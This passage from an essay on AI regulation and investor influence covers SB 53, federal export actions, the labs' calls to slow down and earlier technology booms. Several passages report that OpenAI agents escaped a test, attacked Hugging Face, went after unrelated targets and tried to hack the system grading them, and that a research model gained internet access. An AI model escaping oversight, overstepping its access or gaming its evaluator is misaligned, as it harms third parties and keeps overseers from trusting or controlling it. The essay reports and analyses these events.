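The laws that passed require labs to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, and they penalise false statements about it. SB 1047 would also have let the state challenge a lab's decision to release a model. Under SB 53, a lab that published a weak plan and followed it would probably be within the law.

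The maximum fine also fell. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, it would have been $100 million under SB 1047, but it is $1 million under either of the later laws. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

Even so, these are binding rules on catastrophic risk. Investors helped defeat the stronger version but failed to stop the weaker one. Anthropic angered some investors by endorsing SB 53 before it passed. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming, David Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The accusation fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's heavier duties apply to Anthropic but do not apply to the start-ups that Sacks wanted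 to protect.

### Washington intervenes

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided requiring a licence. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the legal site Lawfare described the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

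This federal intervention was stronger than anything in SB 1047, and it came from an administration whose AI advisers included two venture capitalists. For nineteen days, one of the world's leading labs could not sell its best products. The lab had few of the protections that a statute would provide, such as published criteria and a settled way to appeal. Companies that had worked to avoid a licensing law now faced officials who could block a model at their own discretion.

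### The labs ask to slow down

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A week later more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

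Between those two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

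He proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because researchers would have had little to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive or cheat significantly, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models show these problems clearly enough to work on, so he expects an extra year or two of research to reduce the risk greatly. This is a good answer to the objection that delay by itself achieves nothing, but critics could reply that the rules and institutions needed for slowing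 down take years to build, and that 2023 would have been a good time to start.

Altman agreed within hours. He wrote that the subject had been a "primary topic" at OpenAI for weeks and promised independent evaluators the same access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal.

### How investors answered

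According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wrote that the labs' simplest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to make it, and he told them to go ahead. But he opposed suspending antitrust law to let them "form a cartel", and he wanted product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a product, to discipline the labs instead of an approval process.

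Competition makes it hard for an AI lab to pause alone. Suppose two labs each have $50 billion in annual sales, and one that pauses alone loses $5 billion of that to the other. Both might be willing to pause together, but neither wants to go first. An agreement between them would solve the problem, but antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Sacks has a point that such an agreement could also protect the leaders from competition. But he also opposed a law that would set the same limits for everyone, which would avoid the need for a private deal.

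His preference for liability has a respectable basis, and Europe has moved in the same direction. From December 9, 2026, EU rules treat standalone software as a product, and its maker must pay for harm even if the maker was not careless. But as Shavell showed, liability works poorly when the harm exceeds a company's assets, and the damage Amodei described would exceed what most AI companies could pay.

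Some critics of the investors were just as suspicious of Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may simply have become a poor sales pitch.

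Amodei's competitors agreed with him, which would be odd if he only wanted to protect a lead. But all of them might like to spend less on training, and they risked very little by agreeing in public. Actions that lose money are better evidence, such as OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

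Start-ups and their backers had more immediate worries. *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) describes unease among companies that build on the labs' models. When AI shares fell in November, the investor David Cahn blamed unsustainable spending on data centres and chips, but wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that the technology itself was making "incredible progress". He had raised the same risk in 2024, that investors would lose money.

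These responses continued an old division. In December 2023, Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* described venture capitalists as split over existential risk and regulation. Marc Andreessen answered "Absolutely not" to the voluntary safety guidelines that General Catalyst and others had just signed. Axios added that investors also use their positions to market themselves to founders, which is a reason to give their spending more weight than their posts.

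### A pledge and no law

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalty, so it does not count as a binding rule. Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start, while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

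Officials seemed more annoyed than moved by the warnings. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October, lawmakers and the White House regarded AI's leaders as a political liability.

The labs tried again on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside labs, and would limit the use of AI to build better AI. VandeHei and Allen report that labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable.

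The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Brockman was also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns for light regulation. These positions could be consistent if he wants a national law in place of state ones, but a legislator who wrote a strict national law might reasonably wonder whether he would support or oppose it.

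Sacks again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs could absorb its fixed costs and that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. That would be a strong objection to a law covering every model, but a much weaker one if Congress copied the revenue thresholds in California and New York. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones people can download and alter, so an exemption that met Sacks's objection would leave some of those models uncovered.

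Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was no new law.

### Why the risk returned to the agenda

Amodei had already warned in January of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September his remedy had changed, which he attributes to faster progress since the summer and to the attack on Hugging Face.

Growing capabilities better explain the federal actions in June, which can't have been a response to the attack because OpenAI didn't disclose it until July. Sacks's departure as AI czar in March may have made it easier for officials to act, although Sriram Krishnan, the other venture capitalist, was still in the White House and had helped arrange the voluntary tests in May.

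The employees' letter and the slowdown calls followed the attack, but the letter came so soon afterwards that people had probably begun organising it earlier. Incidents are also hard to separate from capabilities here, because the models of 2023 could not have carried out such an attack, and Amodei was alarmed less by the damage than by what a more capable swarm might do. The attack also provided the kind of evidence that Newsom had found missing two years earlier.

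A change among funders explains the timing least well. No wave of new safety donors appeared in early 2026, and the venture firms most hostile to regulation were raising record sums. But earlier funders help explain who gave the warning. Anthropic started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others who already feared a catastrophe. Far larger sums from investors who mostly wanted a return then helped it become too important to ignore.

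## Which risks were heeded in earlier technology booms

In July 1974, long before AI labs warned about their own work, American biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop some of the experiments that would soon create the biotechnology industry. Genetic engineering, the internet and nanotechnology all came with grand promises, and enough time has passed to compare the risks people discussed with the harms that followed.

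### Genetic engineering, 1973–1982

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching her on a summer course, warned that the altered bacteria might make people ill, and the laboratory dropped the experiment.

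Two years later, another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) argues that this result increased both fear and ambition. Bacteria that could copy a frog's gene might also copy a dangerous one or make human insulin.

Berg and ten colleagues then published the 1974 letter, which asked scientists to pause two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards. Scientists around the world complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre that the Future of Life Institute chose for its AI meeting in 2017. Most were scientists, but *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that company representatives and 16 journalists also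 came. The meeting decided that research could resume under strict guidelines.

The organisers confined the discussion mostly to laboratory accidents. In the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore ruled out discussing military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer of MIT but left him out after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control research.

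Venture capitalists can't have set this agenda, because they had barely begun investing in the field. Morrow wrote that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for most of the cloning work. According to Kenney's *Biotechnology and the Creation of a New Economic Space* (2018), Boyer and Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, the year after Asilomar, and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins put in the first $100,000. But commercial interest came earlier. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, and Berg, who knew about it, worried that publicity would derail the safety talks.

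Kenney adds that publicity about the danger attracted venture capitalists to the field and may have deterred the big drug companies. Warnings about AI may similarly work as advertising.

For Tom Perkins of Kleiner Perkins, "risk" meant the chance that the science would fail. In SKMurphy's 2016 transcript of the film *Something Ventured*, he says he likes to "get rid of the risk as fast as you possibly can". He persuaded Genentech to pay existing laboratories for its first experiments, which cut the estimated cost from $3 million to $250,000. This was shrewd investing, but it did not address the risks that worried the biologists.

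### Rules that companies could ignore

The NIH issued its recombinant DNA guidelines in June 1976, but they were binding only on research it funded, and it asked drug companies to comply voluntarily. An Eli Lilly spokesman said the company would ignore the guidelines when it felt able to guarantee an experiment's safety, according to *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), a draft research proposal. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to license laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* attacked the bill at the time, and Congress never passed it.

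Scientists did much of the lobbying against such laws. Cohen, whose name was on the patent application, was one of them. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

The guidelines still affected which company won the race to make insulin. They were strictest about genes taken from living things, and Genentech's team built its insulin gene from chemicals instead. A rival group from Harvard had to take its work to a high-security military laboratory in England. Klee, a biotechnology writer, thinks that regulation almost destroyed Genentech and that the company succeeded largely by dodging it.

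Genentech announced in 1978 that it had cloned the insulin gene. In October 1980 it went public at $35 a share, and the price passed $80 that day, although the company had no products on the market. Entrepreneurs founded 33 biotechnology firms in 1981, compared with 19 in the eight years to 1978. By then the NIH was relaxing most of its guidelines.

### Two histories of Asilomar

Berg and Singer, who both helped start the debate, call the narrow agenda "deliberate". They write that the meeting was short, human applications were speculative, and public safety was more urgent. Over the next twenty years, scientists carried out millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Regulators loosened the rules as this evidence accumulated, and Berg and Singer consider that approach a model for other technologies.

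The historian Susan Wright disagrees, arguing in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that "the exertion of social interests" settled the controversy and that the technical questions were never resolved. The interests included those of governments, companies and the scientists themselves. In an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, Wright says the organisers had to keep out military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted to support an earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls.

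Wright's comparison with Britain supports this. The British advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. The two policies then converged as Britain began to worry about falling behind. Both countries had the same scientific evidence throughout, so the evidence can't explain why their rules differed.

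Politics could have loosened the rules even if that was also the right decision. The scientists' judgement on laboratory accidents has held up well, but their record on the excluded subjects is mixed. The first gene-edited babies were born in China in 2018, 43 years after the meeting, so Berg and Singer were right that human genetic engineering was not imminent. But military use was much closer. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make plague and other germs resistant to antibiotics. A meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped it, though an open discussion might have prompted other governments to look for it sooner.

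Wright cites Bachrach and Baratz, who argued that people can exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda. Such omissions usually leave no record, but at Asilomar the chairman announced which issues were being left out.

### The internet, 1993–2001

The US government paid for the early internet and at first expected to build its successor too. *Present at the Creation* (Simon, 1998) reports that in December 1992 Al Gore, then vice president-elect, said the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them to private industry, but that by July 1997 the White House credited private leadership with the internet's explosive growth.

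Netscape, the browser company that Marc Andreessen co-founded with backing from Kleiner Perkins, went public in August 1995. US venture investment peaked in 2000 at roughly $105 billion.

On July 1, 1997, the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, writing that online trade would flourish in "a market-driven arena" and not as a regulated industry. Ira Magaziner, who led the work, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). Eighteen federal agencies and many businesses and trade associations had contributed.

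The policy had a good argument for it. Nobody in 1997 knew which online businesses would work, so detailed rules would probably have protected the wrong ones. Billions of people can now find information and communicate cheaply, and a slower, more heavily licensed internet might have reached fewer of them.

Privacy was already a known problem in June 1997, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center found that only 17 of the 100 most visited websites had an explicit privacy policy. The framework discussed privacy but gave industry the first chance to solve it. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only 20% of a random sample of sites collecting personal information at least partly followed four basic principles, such as letting people see the data held about them, and it asked Congress for a law. A new chairman dropped the request in October 2001. Congress has protected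 children's data but has never passed a general privacy law for the internet.

Market power got more attention, partly because it hurt a company that investors owned. Netscape complained that Microsoft was using its control of Windows to shut out rival browsers, and the government sued Microsoft in 1998. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, but cancelled an order to break it up. Venture investors had good reason to want this risk taken seriously, but much less when it came from their own successful companies, such as Google, which Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia backed in 1999 and which later monopolised online search.

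### Ten ways to spoil the Long Boom

On the same day as the framework, *Wired* announced "The Long Boom" on its cover and promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world". Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, calls its central idea "a smug neoliberal fantasy". Barbrook and Cameron had made a similar complaint about the Californian Ideology two years before the *Wired* cover.

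But Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, who forecast the boom, also listed ten developments that could cut it short. *Revisiting the Long Boom* reproduces their warning that the forecast was only "one possible future".

| Possible spoiler | What followed |
|---|---|
| A new cold war between the US and China | Happened, more or less |
| New technology fails to raise productivity | Partly: US productivity grew quickly until about 2004, then slowed |
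| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | Happened |
| European integration stalls | Partly: the EU expanded eastwards in 2004, but Britain left in 2020 |
| Climate change disrupts food supplies | Partly |
| Crime and terrorism make the world fearful | Partly: terrorism did after 2001, but US crime fell |
| Pollution causes a surge in cancer | Did not happen |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail | Partly: oil prices soared by 2008, but solar power became cheap |
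| A plague kills 200 million people | Partly: Covid-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million |
| A social backlash stops progress | Partly: there was a backlash, but technology kept advancing |

Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, calls the list "unbelievably cursed" because so much of it seems to have come true. That is a little generous, since two of the ten items happened roughly as described, seven happened in part, and one did not happen. Even so, few forecasters have published such an accurate list of the ways their own forecasts could fail.

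The list left out any harm that internet companies might do to their customers. None of the ten spoilers was a loss of privacy, a monopoly or a stock-market crash. Most were outside events that could interrupt the boom, and the last was public opposition to it.

Goldfarb and Kirsch report in *Bubbles and Crashes* that the NASDAQ index, which includes many technology shares, rose from 1,005 on the day Netscape went public to 5,132 in March 2000. By September 2002 it had fallen to 1,185, wiping out $4.4 trillion.

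### Nanotechnology, 2000–2010

Nanotechnology uses structures a few billionths of a metre across. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, so after ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine has become about 69 billion. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of material. People called this scenario "grey goo", after what would be left of the living world.

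Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience in April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans "an endangered species". Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil, who later co-founded the Singularity Summits. He proposed that people give up some lines of research altogether. A reply in *The Invisible Future* accepts that he was no Luddite and compares him with Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had warned about nuclear technology.

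Joy's essay appeared just as governments were starting to spend heavily on nanotechnology. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative that January, and governments and large companies supplied most of the money throughout the decade. Lux Research, a consultancy, estimated worldwide spending in 2006 at $12.4 billion, of which venture capitalists provided about $0.7 billion, or 6%.

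Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made the most prominent scientific case against the possibility of grey goo. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control the atoms in a chemical reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his machines would not need fingers because they would bring reactive molecules together in the right position. He added that the ribosomes in living cells already build proteins without fingers.

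Smalley and Drexler published a longer exchange in December 2003. Smalley pressed Drexler on what could replace the water in which living cells do their chemistry, and accused him of having "scared our children". Drexler thought Smalley was misrepresenting his design. Smalley had expertise, but he had also campaigned for the federal nanotechnology initiative and co-founded a company that sold carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, so he had reasons to want the frightening version of nanotechnology dismissed.

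Congress had passed a nanotechnology law the previous month. Drexler's supporters had wanted it to require a study of his assemblers, which they called molecular manufacturing, but the final text required one of "molecular self-assembly", a more ordinary branch of chemistry. They blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group with venture capitalists among its advisers. Officials also had a reason to avoid the subject, since they were asking for billions of dollars for better materials and electronics and didn't want to defend what sounded like science fiction. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such machines would be able to do.

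### From grey goo to toxic particles

As discussion of grey goo faded, people began to worry about whether tiny particles might be poisonous. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they saw no sign that self-replicating machines would arrive in the foreseeable future. But they recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, because a substance can behave differently in very small pieces. Drexler himself wrote that year that manufacturers would not need machines that could replicate uncontrollably, and that deliberate misuse was the greater danger.

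In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment didn't show that people were inhaling enough nanotubes to fall ill. The following year Chinese doctors described seven workers who had lung damage after exposure to a paint containing nanoparticles, two of whom died. Other scientists blamed the fumes and a broken ventilation system, so confirmed harm to people from manufactured nanoparticles remains scarce.

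The National Nanotechnology Initiative spent about $38 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2006, or 2.8% of its $1.35 billion budget. The share rose to nearly 5% by 2010. Researchers at the Woodrow Wilson Center checked the 2006 projects and judged that only about $13 million, or 1% of the budget, went to work highly relevant to safety.

Even 1% is far more than AI safety's share by the earlier rough estimate, which was one dollar for every 630 invested. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 1% is a share of public research and the AI safety estimate compares research with private investment.

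Companies had reason to take nanoparticle toxicity seriously because they could be sued over it. Asbestos claims had bankrupted dozens of firms, and in 2004 the insurer Swiss Re warned that nanoparticles might lead to similar claims. Companies had no such reason to worry about grey goo, the runaway spread of self-replicating nanomachines, because nobody would be left to sue them. This fits Shavell's argument that companies weigh a harm only up to the amount they could be made to pay for it. In this case, the threat of lawsuits happened to direct attention to the more likely danger.

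Bill Joy became a partner at Kleiner Perkins in 2005, and the next year the firm set up a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attacks. A venture firm can evidently invest in protection against a catastrophe when it expects customers for it.

### Why booms favour some stories

Investors in a new technology have little past profit to judge by, so they rely on stories about the future. In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, more than the established chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in a day as eToys had in all of 1999. The chief executive of eToys said the company was losing money "fast on purpose". Investors accepted this because so many internet companies told the same story, that whoever grew fastest would eventually dominate the market.

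To find out when such stories produce a bubble, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They found that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty:** nobody knows which companies will profit or how.
- **Pure plays:** investors can buy shares in firms whose fortunes depend on the technology.
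- **A shared story:** a narrative brings investors' expectations into line.
- **Novices:** many buyers are new to investing.

Electric lighting shows why the last condition matters. In Cleveland, Ohio, local businessmen who knew the inventor Charles Brush financed his company, and its shares rarely changed hands. In London, small investors could buy shares and pay up to two weeks later. The same lighting system led to a bubble in London in 1882 but not in Cleveland. After the crash, Parliament passed restrictions that helped keep much of London dark into the 1890s.

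Goldfarb told Maryland Today, in *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, that bubbles tend to share a "narrative of inevitability". He and Kirsch study prices, but the idea can be extended to which risks get attention. An investor choosing between Yahoo and eToys needs a story about who will win. A warning about competition from Microsoft helps with that choice, but a warning about lost privacy doesn't. Investors would therefore repeat the warning about Microsoft more often, even if nobody tried to suppress the one about privacy.

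Nanotechnology had plenty of dramatic stories but few companies whose shares the public could buy. Nanosys, the best-known venture-backed firm, cancelled its share offering in August 2004. The small number of public companies may be one reason nanotechnology never had a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash.

The economist Carlota Perez offers a broader explanation in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five revolutions since 1771, from mechanised cotton-spinning to computers, each lasting roughly half a century. In the first half, "financial capital", meaning money invested for quick gains, goes into the new technology, and governments mostly leave it alone. After a crash, the second half begins. "Production capital", meaning companies that make and sell things, takes over, and new laws and institutions spread the benefits. On this view, people worry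 least about distribution and market power during the boom and most after the crash.

The scheme fits the late 1990s well, but critics doubt that history is so regular. Five revolutions are a small sample, and historians can dispute when each one began. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak objected to such long-wave theories in 1984, arguing that their supporters had to show what made the waves recur and keep to a timetable. The golden age that Perez expected also did not follow the crash of 2000. She later argued that the crashes of 2000 and 2008 were two parts of the same turning point. She may be right, but her theory is hard to refute if its dates can be moved.

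AI's place in Perez's sequence of technological revolutions is also unclear. She treats it as part of the computer revolution, which should by now be past its speculative half. If AI is instead a sixth revolution, a crash still lies ahead.

### The three booms compared

| | Genetic engineering, 1973–1982 | Internet, 1993–2001 | Nanotechnology, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Government research funds, then venture capital and share buyers | Government at first, then venture capital and share buyers | Mostly governments and large companies |
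| Risks backers discussed | Laboratory accidents, failed science | Regulation, outside shocks, Microsoft's monopoly | Toxic particles, public backlash |
| Risks they set aside | Weapons, human genetic engineering, commercial control | Privacy, the power of their own companies | Grey goo |
| Harms that followed | Soviet weapons research, more secrecy in universities | A $4.4 trillion crash, lost privacy, new monopolies | Signs of toxicity in animals, few confirmed injuries |

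The table gives techno-optimists some support. The two most frightening accidents it lists, grey goo and an epidemic from bacteria altered in a laboratory, have not happened, so people who wanted to press on have been right about both so far. Their record is worse on harms that came from successful use of the technology, such as the loss of privacy.

Job loss was not a leading fear in any of the three booms, so they offer little guidance on it.

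### Where AI differs

AI has attracted far more money. US venture deals came to $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice the total for all of 2000 after adjusting for inflation. The biologists who paused experiments in 1974 had no sales to lose, and many depended on the same public funder. AI labs have competitors and shareholders, and they have computing contracts to pay for.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also differ from earlier figures in that they sell the products they warn about. Berg was an academic when he wrote his letter, and Joy's company made computers, not assemblers. Critics can more easily dismiss Amodei's and Altman's warnings as marketing, but would find it harder to call them ignorant, since both men know their products better than any outsider.

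Fears about recombinant DNA faded because experiment after experiment proved harmless. The evidence on AI is moving in a different direction. AI models have recently broken out of tests and attacked other companies' computers, which earlier models could not have done.

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. The AI labs' voluntary pledges follow that example, but self-government is much harder for companies competing with each other.

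Three cases are too few to show a general pattern in technology booms. If backers had an even chance of overlooking the most important harm in each boom, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that they overlooked it in all three. These booms are also well known partly because of the arguments about them, so they may not be typical. The cases are not independent either, since Kleiner Perkins backed Genentech, Netscape and Google and later hired Joy.

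Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this kind of mistake to studying only the diets of winning racehorses. If the winners ate a lot of oats, the losers may have too. To learn whether investors make people overlook certain risks, one would also have to study technologies that spread without venture capital or a boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch name polyester and the laser as two that never had a bubble. If people were just as slow to notice the harms of these technologies, investors would not be to blame.

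## Tests of how much influence investors have had

Researchers cannot compare the AI boom with one that had no venture capitalists. But if investors have set the agenda, attention to a risk should change after they act, and change more where they are active. The change should also be one that would not have happened without them.

### What the data can check

Timing is the easiest of these to check because essays, donations and appointments have dates, but it can mislead. Marc Andreessen wrote his June 2023 essay because he thought panic about AI had already reached Washington, so in that case the attention came before the essay.

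Comparing places helps separate investors' influence from changes that happen everywhere. Suppose legislators in ten states where investors spend money introduce 20 AI safety bills one year and 12 the next, while legislators in ten similar states without such spending go from 20 to 15. The drop of five in the second group suggests that the first group would have introduced five fewer bills even without the spending, so the spending may account for the other three of its eight-bill drop.

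Investors' influence is hard to measure from real cases because investors choose where to spend. The super PAC Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores because he had already co-written a safety law. A researcher who only correlated investors' spending with politicians' attention to safety might mistakenly conclude that the money makes politicians care more about safety. Records of lobbying and political donations are also incomplete.

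When an investor loses power for a reason unrelated to AI, later events can help show what would have happened without their influence. David Sacks lost power this way when he reached the limit on his working days as AI czar. The federal government acted on catastrophic risk over the next three months, which is consistent with Sacks having held back such action. But he continued to advise the president, AI models were improving at the same time, and this is only one case.

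### What the public worries about

Several recent polls asked Americans about at least one of the three risks. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and CBS News (2026) polled adults in May. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger safeguards, published its own poll.

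| Risk | Opinion | Share who agree | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 71% | Pew |
| Job loss | Protecting workers should be a high priority for the government | About 80% | AP-NORC |
| Concentration | AI companies are trying to give themselves more power | 78% | CBS News |
| Catastrophe | Keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government | About 80% | AP-NORC |
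| Catastrophe | Advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | About half | Future of Life Institute |

Many people therefore express concern about each risk when a pollster raises it. But "human control" could mean preventing an AI takeover or having a doctor check a diagnosis, so the 80% figure probably overstates fear of catastrophe. When voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

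Pollsters also help decide which worries get recorded. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* compares concern about job loss, bias, impersonation, inaccurate information and several other harms, but not catastrophe or concentration of power.

Pew's surveys also allow a test of timing. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and the open letter calling for a pause followed in March 2023. Andreessen's manifesto, Sacks's appointment and Leading the Future all came after the rise, and none was followed by a clear fall in concern.

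Investors' optimism doesn't seem to have reassured the public. But public opinion is weak evidence of its effect on officials and journalists, whom Andreessen said he was trying to reach.

Voters' priorities also differ from the administration's. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half of adults say promoting innovation should be a high priority in AI policy, and slightly fewer say so about competing with China. President Trump cites China as a reason not to slow down. Public opinion therefore doesn't explain his emphasis well, but that doesn't prove he got it from investors.

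### What AI experts think

Listening to experts might make politicians worry less about AI than voters do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's surveys of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so the sample may not represent the whole field.

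Only 25% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 56% of the public, and 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of the public. A legislator who consulted these experts would therefore hear less about job loss than one who consulted voters, even if no investor had spoken to either legislator.

Expert opinion explains opposition to regulation less well. About 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far, as did about 60% of the public.

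Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust the industry more, or people who trust it may be more willing to work there.

### The votes on data centres

Unlike opinion polls, local votes can stop construction. On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Eleven of those 17 bans were in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments.

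*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the data center ballot contests took place in ten states and that the main concerns were electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. These concerns do not include job loss, concentration or catastrophe, although some voters may have used the ballot to express a wider dislike of AI.

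The results show that people can get binding rules on an AI-related harm over a rich industry's opposition. But the results can't show whether investors' money works better in some towns than in others, because all but one of the 41 were the same. The towns also aren't typical, because someone there cared enough to put the question on the ballot.

### What founders believed before the boom

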